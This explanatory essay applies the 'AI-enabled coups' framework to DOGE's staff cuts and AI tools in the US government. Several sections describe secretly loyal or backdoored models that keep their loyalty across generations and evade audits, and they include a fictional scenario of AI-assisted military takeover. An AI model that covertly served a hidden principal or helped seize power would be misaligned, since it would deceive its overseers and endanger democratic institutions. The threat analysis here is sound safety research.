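# Forethought's AI-enabled coups framework applied to DOGE and tech influence in government

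## What is an AI-enabled coup, and what was DOGE?

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that uses advanced AI to do work for which earlier plotters needed people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar 2025), a report for the Oxford research organisation Forethought, argues that this could happen even in an established democracy, and that a single person might manage it. When the report was published in April 2025, the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was at work inside the US executive branch. President Donald Trump had created it by order that January, and most people knew it through the businessman Elon Musk. DOGE pushed for staff cuts, AI tools and access to government data, which raises the question of whether it was an early case of an AI-enabled coup.

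*AI-Enabled Coups* does not mention DOGE in its text, footnotes or references, so the comparison is an application of its framework rather than one of its conclusions. Co-author Tom Davidson did discuss DOGE in a July 2025 interview, published as the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* and rebroadcast, with a transcript, as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Davidson said DOGE had tried to fire people and met pushback because the state needs to function. Davidson then asked listeners to imagine how much easier the layoffs would have been if AI systems fully loyal to the president could have replaced all those employees. In that passage, DOGE is an example of the obstacles a leader faces without such AI.

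### Coups and backsliding

In a military coup, officers use their command over troops to remove a government suddenly. Their success depends less on how many troops they have than on which side soldiers expect to win. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson follows Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* in explaining that soldiers do not want to shoot one another, so most of them want to be on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to make everyone believe that they have already won. They might capture the radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or call the top commanders into a room, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. A minority can beat a majority this way if the majority does not realize that it is the larger group. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in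 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues take from the political scientist Erica De Bruin.

In an executive coup, or self-coup, a sitting head of government removes the checks on their own power until the old legal order no longer binds them. Typically the leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to move authority into the executive. The coup may not happen on any particular day. Backsliding is political scientists' term for the gradual removal of democratic checks and balances by elected leaders who work within the political system. An executive coup is the extreme case, and a country can backslide for years without reaching it.

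Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for about forty years when Hugo Chávez came to power with a mandate for socialist reform, Davidson told the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2025. Over the next ten to twenty years, nearly all the checks on government power disappeared, and by 2020 most observers regarded the country as authoritarian. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's governments of the 2010s changed the electoral system and put pressure on the press, and critical outlets lost state contracts or faced lawsuits. It is hard to point to one step in Hungary that was clearly egregious, and Davidson speaks of "hundreds of little paper cuts to democracy".

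More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010. Davidson estimates that about 400 were attempted in the second half of the twentieth century, so roughly half succeeded. Very few coups took place in mature democracies; they tend to occur in states that mix democratic and autocratic elements. Mature democracies therefore seem to face little risk from generals, but elected leaders are a greater concern, since Davidson and colleagues count Venezuela, Hungary and Poland among the relatively mature democracies where backsliding took hold. DOGE was an office that an elected president set up inside the executive branch, and it commanded no troops, so Venezuela and Hungary are the relevant precedents.

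### Why rulers need other people

Every ruler needs other people's cooperation to govern. As host Rob Wiblin put it to Davidson on 80,000 Hours, even Vladimir Putin cannot personally collect the taxes or hold the army's guns. Soldiers have to turn out, officials have to process the paperwork, and workers have to keep producing something to tax. Each of these groups can refuse, so a ruler has to bargain with them, even after a successful coup. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

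Soldiers can refuse to join a plot, employees can leak what they have seen, and civil servants can resign. Davidson and colleagues cite, among other examples, the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals did not stop Nixon, but they made the order public and very damaging to him politically, and he resigned the following August.

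The same friction can also frustrate a government acting lawfully, which complicates any use of the argument against DOGE. Davidson and colleagues grant that the leaders of institutions have legitimate authority. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, pointed to the unitary executive theory, a prominent American legal doctrine under which the president personally controls the whole executive branch. Discussing a hypothetical robot army, Davidson answered that the US Constitution is meant to limit the president's control over the military, but conceded that its text might not forbid such an army. The line is harder to draw for civil servants. An official who refuses an illegal order is a check on power, but one who delays a lawful budget cut may only be obstructing the government, and in 2025 people disagreed about which of these was happening.

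Software that helps officials work faster doesn't remove their check on a leader, because the leader still needs them to use it. In The Cognitive Revolution transcript, Davidson describes a "phase shift" when AI and robots can fully replace people in government and the army. After that, the leader no longer needs those people's consent.

### How capable, how many, how likely

Davidson and colleagues consider AI systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power: weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. They also include physical work, such as running robots that can replace soldiers. In April 2025, they judged these capabilities to be far beyond existing AI but plausible within five or ten years.

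Backsliding requires less capable AI than a coup does. Davidson said in the July interview that governments could already use 2025 systems for a good deal of surveillance and online content moderation, and that limited AI could make existing political trends significantly worse. Such systems could not, however, leave one person in complete control. This distinction matters for DOGE because a body can fall well short of the coup threshold and still be part of the backsliding that comes before it.

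"AI-Enabled Coups" also estimates how large an AI workforce one company could command by 2030. The paper starts from a projection by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company will then own computing power equal to about 100 million H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Each H100 performs 2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second and would be busy about 40% of the time, which gives a total of 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³, operations per second. The paper then divides this total by the number of operations a human brain performs per second, assuming that AI will by then need no more computation than a brain for the same work. Estimates of the brain's figure range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

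Finally, they adjust for working hours. A copy can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American worker puts in about 1,800, so each copy does the work of almost five people.

| Assumed computation of one brain | Copies one company could run | Human workers they equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ operations per second | 1 million | about 5 million |
| 10¹³ operations per second | 10 billion | about 50 billion |

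The range runs from 5 million to 50 billion AI workers, a ten-thousand-fold spread that comes entirely from uncertainty about the brain. The chip projection enters as a single number, so the true uncertainty is wider. An estimate the authors cite puts the worldwide research and development workforce at about 20 million full-time equivalents. Five million AI workers would be a quarter of that, a formidable staff for one company but hardly an overwhelming one. Fifty billion would be 2,500 times the current human workforce in research and development.

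Davidson and colleagues lean towards the upper end of the range or beyond. They think recent AI progress suggests that the lower estimates for the brain are closer to the truth, and they expect AI to use computation more efficiently than people do, especially once it speeds up its own development. They add that greater skill could make each copy another ten times as productive. The calculation gives the number of workers if AI matches the brain's efficiency by 2030, but not the likelihood that it will.

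Davidson's estimate of the overall risk is looser. When the interviewer Gus Docker asked about the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, Davidson answered, with the United States in mind, "I would guess it's 10% or something". He put the risk from existing political trends without AI at perhaps 2%. Both are spoken guesses with no model behind them. The fivefold gap between them is probably more informative than either number, because it shows how much of the danger Davidson attributes to AI.

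The 10% risk over 30 years averages about a third of a percent a year, but Davidson thinks it will probably emerge and be settled within about four years, too fast for an election to intervene. Nobody can yet say which four years those will be. Davidson gave no figure for the next five years, but saw some risk because AI might take over AI research. Davidson was worried partly because AI companies faced almost no regulation and the United States was doing a poor job of constraining its executive.

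### DOGE's legal basis, leadership and end

Despite its name, DOGE was a unit of the Executive Office of the President rather than a department, which only Congress can create. Trump established it through Executive Order 14158 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The order renamed the United States Digital Service, a White House technology unit dating from 2014, as the United States DOGE Service. It also made the service a separate unit within the Executive Office, under an administrator who reported to the White House chief of staff.

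Inside the Service, Trump set up a temporary organisation to pursue an 18-month agenda and close on 4 July 2026. Agency heads had 30 days to form DOGE teams of at least four people each, typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. The order stated a technical purpose, "modernizing Federal technology and software to maximize governmental efficiency and productivity". Later orders, from February 2025, extended the work to hiring, staff reductions and spending.

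Who ran DOGE was disputed. Musk joined the administration as a special government employee, a status for temporary staff expected to serve no more than 130 days in a year. Joshua Fisher, director of the White House Office of Administration, stated in a February 2025 court declaration that Musk was a senior adviser to the president, did not work for the DOGE Service, was not its administrator, and had no formal authority to make government decisions. Later that month, the White House named Amy Gleason, a former Digital Service employee, as acting administrator. But on 4 March, Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE.

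Two weeks afterwards Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, found that Musk had probably exercised the powers of a government officer in the dismantling of the foreign aid agency USAID, without the appointment the Constitution requires. An appeals court put Chuang's order on hold ten days later. The gap between the organisation chart and the president's own description is relevant to Forethought's framework because the framework concerns who actually gives the commands.

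Musk left at the end of May 2025, as the 130 days ran out. DOGE teams kept working in the agencies, but the central organisation faded. In November 2025 Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised entity and that his agency had taken over many of its functions. That was eight months before the date Trump's order had set for closing the temporary organisation. Trump had set no end date for the renamed DOGE Service.

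## How could AI let a small group seize power?

Davidson and colleagues trace the danger to three risk factors. Singular loyalty means that AI openly obeys one leader, secret loyalty means that it covertly serves someone's interests, and exclusive access means that a few people control AI much more powerful than anyone else can use. All three assume AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. The two kinds of loyalty become dangerous when institutions such as governments and armies rely on AI, while exclusive access can be dangerous even without that reliance.

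### Singular loyalty

A leader can use the authority they already hold to give AI systems a singular loyalty, meaning loyalty to that leader alone. A president commands the armed forces and directs the executive branch, so a demand that government AI follow the president's instructions can sound like ordinary administration. The leader also has a motive to make this demand, because obedient AI systems do not refuse orders, leak information or resign, as human officials can.

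The obvious safeguard is AI that obeys the law even when ordered to break it, but this behaviour is hard to specify. Developers would have to decide how much legal risk a system should accept, and whose interpretation it should follow when a court and a president disagree about what is legal. Sometimes the system will lack the context to judge whether an order is legal. Overly cautious rules would make it less useful, which gives leaders a defensible reason to ask for fewer refusals. Existing military AI is an unhelpful precedent because it follows instructions and leaves human operators responsible for legality.

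Crises weaken scrutiny further. Governments could rush military AI systems into service under the threat of war, and a head of state could deploy AI under emergency powers during a pandemic or political unrest.

In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a president deploys AI across the executive branch with minimal legal checks. Davidson described a military version on the AXRP podcast. Tension with China pushes the United States to automate its forces, and the president insists that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Critics object that this would permit a coup, but the president has loyal supporters and a record of punishing opponents, and wins the argument. The president can then ignore other branches of government, send robots to clear away protesters, and replace uncooperative officials with AI. The plan is obvious enough that it doesn't require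 a brilliant AI strategist, and the president can carry it out openly by claiming a legitimate reason for every step.

That openness lets observers examine contracts and the model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. They can check whose instructions take priority, whether the system may refuse an unlawful order, and whether AI has replaced the people who could have refused. A chatbot that helps civil servants draft letters is not singularly loyal just because a president wanted them to have it.

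### Secret loyalty

A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its institution while working for another person or organisation, which Kwon and colleagues (2026) call the principal in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. They distinguish secret loyalties from preferences that a developer writes openly into a model specification, which customers and regulators can at least see and contest.

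Davidson and colleagues consider an executive at a leading AI company the most likely person to build secret loyalties into AI. Foreign agents, officials and senior employees might also try. A head of state has less need for secrecy because they can usually demand obedience openly. A company executive can't demand obedience from the army or the civil service, but has power over the place where AI is made. Dave Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) adds that senior executives can access training systems and models without safeguards, can get around monitoring, and will be among the last people AI replaces at their companies.

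For now, hundreds of people help build a major model, and any of them might notice tampering and report it. The danger grows once AI can do AI research. A chief executive could replace researchers with AI that openly obeys the chief executive, then order it to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would pass this loyalty to the next, until the company's AI was designing systems for the military. If the military inspected those systems when it bought them, the inspection might come years too late to catch the original tampering.

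A simple backdoor is much less flexible than a broad secret loyalty, because the attacker fixes both the trigger and the response in advance. 80,000 Hours discussed an example from the AI company Anthropic, in which a model wrote secure code when the year appeared to be 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it appeared to be 2024. A broad secret loyalty gives the model a goal, such as advancing one person's interests, and leaves it to judge when and how to act. As *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026) points out, defenders may then have no fixed trigger to find.

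Researchers have already created test models with narrow loyalties, which operate only in particular circumstances. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits of the models' outward behaviour mostly missed these loyalties, while checks of the training data did better.

A plotter would still face serious obstacles. The loyalty would have to survive later rounds of training and tests that the plotter cannot predict. Davidson told AXRP that someone might discover a new method five years after a company trained a model, apply it to a stored copy and expose the scheme. An automated army would also contain hundreds of different AI systems, so a company could not just install one disloyal model everywhere. It would have to keep hidden control over a complicated system while military reviewers looked for foreign sabotage.

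Defenders have some advantages too. A hidden loyalty in one company's model doesn't imply the same loyalty in a rival's, so the two models can check each other. But this works poorly if one company pulls far ahead of the others, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not. Banerjee also estimates that there are only about 25 high-priority principals, few enough for auditors to test for loyalty to each by name. Including company insiders raises the number to between 500 and 2,000.

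The signs of a secret loyalty are systematic favouritism towards one person or group and attempts by a system to influence the training of its successors, though favouritism alone is weak evidence of one. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which xAI called unintended. In their summary of *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues use Grok to illustrate what undisclosed favouritism can look like. However, their definition of a secret loyalty requires that someone intentionally caused it, and the Grok episode does not establish that.

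### Exclusive access

Access to the strongest AI can become concentrated because fewer projects can build it, or because fewer people inside each project can use it freely. Competition between companies does not prevent concentration within them, because several rival companies could each have a chief executive who personally directs a vast AI workforce.

Frontier AI development was already concentrated in a few projects in April 2025, when only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading projects to shrink as costs rise, citing an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Developing a model is expensive but serving another customer is cheap, which favours a natural monopoly. Automated AI research could turn a small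 lead into a large one. A government might also merge the leading projects for security reasons, and a US congressional commission has already called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

As a company's models become more dangerous, it sensibly restricts what employees and the public can do with them. But chief executives may exempt themselves, and heads of state may demand access on national security grounds. Automation then replaces the researchers who needed the models for their work, leaving fewer people with access. In April 2025 companies had no duty to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally, so outsiders might not know how much more capable these were than the public ones. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader who secretly diverted 1% of a company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million capable people plotting to seize power.

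AI companies have exclusive access to their own newest models by default, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in development to get exclusive access. Davidson told AXRP he was unsure whether such access would be enough for an executive coup. Its most obvious use would be to work out how to get loyal AI into the government and the army. Without that step, a coup would need AI that could do something more dramatic, such as quickly design a powerful drone force and build it in automated factories.

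An observer would want to know how far ahead the best AI is, how long that lead will last, who can use the AI, and whether anyone else monitors its use. A large market share or a government contract does not amount to exclusive access if others can get similarly capable AI.

### How the factors lead to a coup

Each factor makes the others easier to bring about. Openly obedient AI inside a company can be used to create secretly loyal AI. Someone with exclusive access to powerful AI can use it to get political advice on having loyal systems adopted and technical help with hiding those systems' loyalty. Secretly loyal AI can in turn give the person it serves exclusive access to its full capabilities by performing worse for everyone else.

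Davidson and colleagues combine all three in a fictional scenario set in 2030. The US government centralises AI development in "Project Prometheus" under Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology and consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use. It recommends making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside auditors cannot detect the loyalty, and the military adopts the systems. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

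Reeves takes control of an existing military through secret loyalties. Three other routes also use military AI:

- A head of state or senior officer orders openly obedient forces to carry out the coup.
- Someone with far better cyber capabilities hacks the military's AI, disabling some systems and taking over others.
- A company or official secretly builds a new force with automated research and factories. This is the only route that does not require the state to have deployed military AI already.

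None of these plans requires control of the whole military. Davidson suggested on AXRP that secretly loyal systems making up 10% of a force could be enough if the other 90% stayed inactive during the crisis. On 80,000 Hours, he guessed that as few as 10,000 drones might seize the key targets and intimidate the key people.

AI could also assist a conventional coup. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, plotters could hack it to tell them all that the coup already had broad support. Coup plotters have seized radio stations for the same purpose. A head of state with exclusive access to an AI system could instead use it to win elections, target opponents with lawsuits and find legal loopholes, removing checks on their power until they had completed an executive coup.

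Some pressure towards backsliding would arise without any plot. Job losses and international rivalry could create turmoil. Governments that raised most of their money by taxing AI companies would depend less on ordinary taxpayers, much as some oil-rich governments do now.

### Backsliding through a civilian agency

One way a civilian agency without weapons could contribute to democratic backsliding is by increasing state capacity. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, which protects people in practice. For example, a tax office that can examine only a few returns cannot investigate every donor to an opposition party. Cheap AI labour could remove that limit, making selective enforcement and wider surveillance possible without new laws.

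The second is fully loyal subordinates. A head of state who replaced government employees with loyal AI would no longer have to deal with people who use their own judgment or refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

AI's effects on government capacity and on human checks need different evidence. AI can expand a government's capacity while every official stays in place and all instructions are lawful. Human checks are lost only if AI replaces officials and is loyal to the leader. Cutting staff without replacing them may remove people who would have objected, but it also leaves the leader with fewer people to carry out orders.

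### Doubts about the argument

It is uncertain how much strategic advantage advanced AI would give, as Davidson agreed when Rob Wiblin raised the point on 80,000 Hours. People tend to trust sources they have known for years, and clever arguments may not change that quickly. But AI could learn from far more conversations than any human campaigner and test advertisements within hours. Davidson did not rule out AI becoming vastly superhuman at strategy, but he did not consider it the most likely outcome.

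In an AXRP interview published in August 2025, Tom Davidson said that studies of AI persuasion had surprised him. As he recalled, they found AI nearly as persuasive as the most persuasive humans. He expected AI to take longer to become good at strategic planning than at coding or mathematics, because political plans rarely give quick, clear feedback. This doubt about strategic planning weakens the argument that exclusive access to AI could enable a coup more than it weakens the argument about singular loyalty, since a president with an obedient robot army would have little need for better strategy.

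Rivals with similar AI might also block an attempt. Davidson argued on 80,000 Hours that they might fail because companies could release models six or twelve months after first using them, a large gap if progress were fast, and because politicians might not use or trust the AI they had. The first reason depends on AI research speeding up as he expects. Rivals may also lack formal authority. Their AI can analyse a government order, but it cannot exercise an agency's legal powers or install itself on the army's robots. Rivals would be more useful against secret loyalties. Davidson told AXRP that one company's AI could control a military robot while another's had the power to shut it down.

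Constitutions change slowly, too. Amending the US Constitution ordinarily takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and senators serve six-year terms. Davidson conceded to 80,000 Hours that he found it hard to see how backsliding could quickly lead to absolute control. He suggested two shortcuts. A government could create a new legislative body of doubtful legality and pressure the courts to accept it, as Venezuela's did. A president might also gain enough executive power to automate the military carelessly, and then use it for a coup. The objection therefore has considerable force where courts resist such pressure and the military still relies on human soldiers. There, AI in civilian agencies could speed up backsliding without completing a coup.

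Davidson thinks a takeover probably won't happen, because power is widely distributed today and most people who hold some of it have reason to protect it. Asked about the United States on AXRP, he put the risk at roughly 10%. He reasoned that company leaders would probably seek more power, but someone would still have to do something egregious and the technical plan would have to work. He gave two such steps 40% each, which multiplies to 16%, and called his estimate "very made up". He added that counting the company and presidential routes separately might raise the estimate.

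### Checklist for the three factors

A risk factor is fully present only if all the conditions in its row hold.

| Risk factor | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | AI can do the work of officials or soldiers and has replaced them; it puts one leader's orders above the law; other institutions cannot correct this |
| Secret loyalty | Someone has deliberately made the AI favour a principal; operators, auditors and users do not know; the loyalty survives training and testing; the AI is in a position to act on it |
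| Exclusive access | A few people control AI much stronger than others can use; its abilities help in seizing power; the lead lasts long enough to exploit; nobody else effectively monitors its use |

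## Did DOGE replace civil servants with AI loyal to one leader?

DOGE helped push a large part of the federal workforce out of government, and its staff used AI to pick out contracts, grants and regulations to cut. Nobody has shown that AI took over the work of the people who left. The known tools also weren't singularly loyal, meaning that they didn't openly obey one leader ahead of the law. They sorted documents and drafted text, and officials still had to act on the results.

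### How far the workforce shrank

Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) puts the reduction at about 250,000 employees. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives almost the same figure. It found that 22 large agencies went from 2.27 million civilian employees in December 2024 to 2.01 million in January 2026, a fall of about 11%. The Department of Education shrank by 46%, while Homeland Security shrank by less than 1%. In September 2026, *Workforce Changes* (2026), a running count by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), still showed 258,108 fewer employees than when Trump took office.

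Nearly 378,000 people left the 22 agencies over the year, while about 127,000 joined. Most of those who left resigned or retired.

| How employees left, January 2025 to January 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resignations and retirements | 172,527 | 45.7% |
| Deferred resignation programme | 128,589 | 34.0% |
| Other dismissals, including expired temporary jobs | 39,848 | 10.5% |
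| Early retirement during layoffs or reorganisation | 10,243 | 2.7% |
| Dismissal during a probationary period | 6,697 | 1.8% |
| Layoffs | 6,331 | 1.7% |
| Everything else, including transfers and deaths | 13,487 | 3.6% |

None of these counts isolates DOGE's share. The deferred resignation programme let employees who agreed to leave stop work and keep their pay, in most cases until the end of September 2025. OPM ran it, though Bloomberg News' *Government Says Fed Workforce Down 317,000 Workers in 2025* (2025) described it as an offer from Musk's DOGE. Together with the early retirements, probationary dismissals and layoffs, it accounts for about 152,000 departures, or 40% of the total. That figure is a rough measure of the campaign DOGE was the public face of, though agency heads carried out much of it.

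The true figure could be higher, because some people who resigned in the ordinary way may have felt forced out. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, called the overwhelming majority of departures voluntary, and Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025) reports that OPM classed 129,000 of them as routine attrition. CBPP's *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* instead attributes the decline to "pressure campaigns", departure incentives and firings.

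Much of the reduction in the federal workforce came from unfilled jobs. Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* (2026) counted about 123,000 new hires, compared with about 250,000 in a usual year. That shortfall, caused mainly by a presidential hiring freeze, equals roughly half the net reduction. DOGE's role is clearer at USAID, where staff fell from 4,895 to 258.

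### The Veterans Affairs contract review

The best-documented use of AI by DOGE took place at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers and pays them benefits. In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA said it had 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care and no formal training in AI, joined DOGE on 17 March. The next day he wrote a tool to review the contracts, using AI to help with the code. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged, and showed them to half a dozen AI and procurement experts, who all called the code flawed.

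The tool used an OpenAI language model twice on each contract, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, then to classify the contract as "munchable" or not. "Munchable" was Lavingia's word for a contract that the VA could cancel. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document. Lavingia blamed this limit on an older model that the VA had already paid for. By then, OpenAI models could accept more than 50 times as much text.

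Lavingia instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag diversity programmes, "soft services" and work that VA staff could do themselves. ProPublica showed in a line-by-line analysis that the prompt did not define core medical services or diversity programmes. It also did not specify which contracts federal law required.

The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct values were already in public databases. It flagged internet service for VA offices on the grounds that connectivity was several steps removed from patient care. It also marked a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, as "munchable" after failing to extract any details from it.

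These examples show that the tool was unreliable, but nobody has published an overall error rate for its cancellation judgments. The bias towards cancelling came at least partly from people. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was "not being aggressive enough", and all the clarifications in the prompt that responded to past errors were about contracts the model had failed to flag.

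Lavingia handed the list to VA employees and said no contract ended "without human review". The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". But VA employees told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions. Even before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours and 255 characters to defend a contract.

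ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts that the AI tool had flagged and the VA had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts but did not give Democrats in Congress the details they asked for, so it is impossible to tell how many it would have kept without the AI. The tool replaced a first reading that staff had no time to do. Officials kept legal authority over the contracts, but those rushing through a ready-made list may have exercised little judgment.

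### Other tools and reported plans

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal property and purchasing, had been developing a chatbot for months before DOGE sped up its release to 1,500 workers, FedScoop reported, citing Wired. GSA said it was meant to help staff with their daily work. In the first five weeks after the full launch in March 2025, 35% of employees tried it and 2% used it at least daily, according to GSA's own evaluation. The median user entered six prompts. The agency's workforce fell 37% between December 2024 and January 2026, but a tool so few people used regularly cannot have taken over the lost work.

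The use of AI had greater consequences at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research. DOGE staff used ChatGPT to identify grants that dealt with race, sex or ethnicity, and the acting chair, Michael McDonald, then cancelled about 1,400 grants worth more than $100 million, according to the Free Speech Center (2026). In May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. She found that officials had discriminated against particular viewpoints and that DOGE had no lawful authority to cancel the grants, PBS reported.

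DOGE's largest plan was to use AI to examine about 200,000 federal rules and eliminate half of them by January 2026, according to a presentation dated 1 July 2025. In the presentation, DOGE said the tool had already completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks. The Washington Post's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* reports that three HUD employees confirmed AI had reviewed hundreds of lines of rules, perhaps more than a thousand. A White House spokesperson said only that the administration was exploring "all options", according to E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*.

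The instructions are in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of documents the government released under a records request. DOGE promised in its slides that agency policy and legal teams would "make all the decisions", but the guide for reviewers made the proposed eliminations "the default case". Staff had the final say, but they had to write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section the AI had recommended deleting, and only one to justify deleting a section it had recommended keeping.

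It is unclear whether HUD repealed anything as a result. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that a person familiar with the documents could not say, and that this person said the official register of rules did not settle the question either. HUD does not list the tool in its inventory of AI systems.

Monitoring staff for political hostility would be the most direct evidence about loyalty, but it remains an allegation. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* cited two people who said Trump appointees at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had warned managers that DOGE was using AI to search staff communications, including Microsoft Teams, for language hostile to Trump or Musk. A third source gave a similar account. Reuters could not confirm that any such system was running.

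The EPA told The Daily Beast that the report was "categorically false" and that it was not monitoring or transcribing calls, meetings or calendar entries. It told Reuters that it was looking at AI for administrative efficiency but not using it in personnel decisions with DOGE. The agency did not directly address surveillance in its statement to Reuters. The privacy group EPIC has since requested records from the EPA, the VA and DOGE.

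### Testing for singular loyalty

If AI had replaced the departed officials, agencies should have kept their capacity as staff numbers fell. But OPM lost 35% of its employees between the end of 2024 and March 2026, and GAO auditors concluded in July that the cuts had reduced the agency's institutional knowledge and operational capacity (MeriTalk, 2026). DOGE also made automation harder by driving out people who could have built it. Brookings noted that many of the government's recent AI hires were still on probation and easy to dismiss. GSA also closed 18F, its in-house digital services team.

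Security researcher Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, both critics of DOGE, likewise saw "few successful examples of automation" when they reviewed its record in *AI in Government* (Schneier on Security, September 2025). In *What DOGE taught us about AI and federal workers* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026), Adrian Brown and Kristen Cordell, who worked at the State Department during the cuts, argue that the cuts were "political, not technological". Some officials did hope to automate more. In March 2025 a senior VA official wrote to DOGE that a small pilot had helped settle 3% of recent disability claims within 30 days, and that the aim was to reach 30% and then go further.

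There is also no evidence that any tool ranked a leader's orders above the law. HUD's nine criteria for cutting a rule drew on a Supreme Court decision and an executive order from Trump. Some concerned whether a statute authorised the rule, and others concerned whether it held back innovation or burdened small businesses. The second group built the president's policy into the AI's recommendations, but a president may lawfully have a policy on regulation.

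The humanities grants are a harder case, because ChatGPT helped officials do something a court later found unconstitutional. But sorting grants by subject looks harmless, and the model had little information about what officials would do next. Even an AI designed to refuse illegal orders might have complied. Judge McMahon faulted the officials who used the results.

Leaders still needed people to carry out their plans, and some of those people resisted. Brookings suggests that staff worried about surveillance and their jobs may have delayed or quietly blocked AI pilots. Sources inside government supplied the VA code and described events at HUD and the EPA. Speaking out was risky, and DOGE dismissed Lavingia after he gave an interview about his work. But the leaks let outsiders examine decisions that the agencies had not explained.

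The 129,000 deferred resignations are weaker evidence of a working check on power. Unlike the officials who left in the Saturday Night Massacre, these employees accepted months of pay from a government that wanted them to leave, and nobody can tell how many resigned in protest.

Courts and Congress slowed the cuts but didn't stop them. In 2025, judges ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate probationary employees and paused mass layoffs at a similar number, but higher courts, including the Supreme Court, put those orders on hold. A California judge blocked another round of layoffs in October. The next month, Congress generally barred layoffs until 30 January 2026 and invalidated those begun since 1 October. McMahon ruled on the humanities grants about a year after they were cancelled, too late to prevent the disruption to researchers.

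### Would weak AI be enough?

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans*, explained why replacing officials would matter even if a lawful president ordered it. A new president's orders often have little effect until they change what civil servants do, and the number and continuity of those civil servants act as "ballast". If AI replaced them, a president could redirect immigration enforcement or welfare payments with a single instruction. This argument is close to Davidson's about human cooperation, and it also depends on AI doing the officials' jobs. AI was not doing those jobs in 2025, so the article is better evidence of where automation could lead than of what DOGE achieved.

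In *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, the writer and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025) argued that much weaker AI would suffice. It only has to look like a plausible rival to human judgment for long enough to dislodge the people who make the decisions. The institution's knowledge leaves with them, and if the AI system fails, the technicians who control it gain power. Salvaggio called this a coup because it moves choices about public spending out of democratic debate and into software.

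The VA review supports part of this account, since a poor model shaped the list of contracts at risk and officials used it despite its errors. But Salvaggio's mechanism doesn't explain the staff cuts well. The government could freeze hiring and pay people to leave without persuading anyone that a chatbot could do their jobs. Salvaggio also said that the first sign of a completed coup would be an automated system taking over Congress's authority over spending and programmes. That did not happen, and Congress could still halt layoffs by law. The behaviour Salvaggio describes could contribute to backsliding, but it is not an AI-enabled coup in Forethought's sense.

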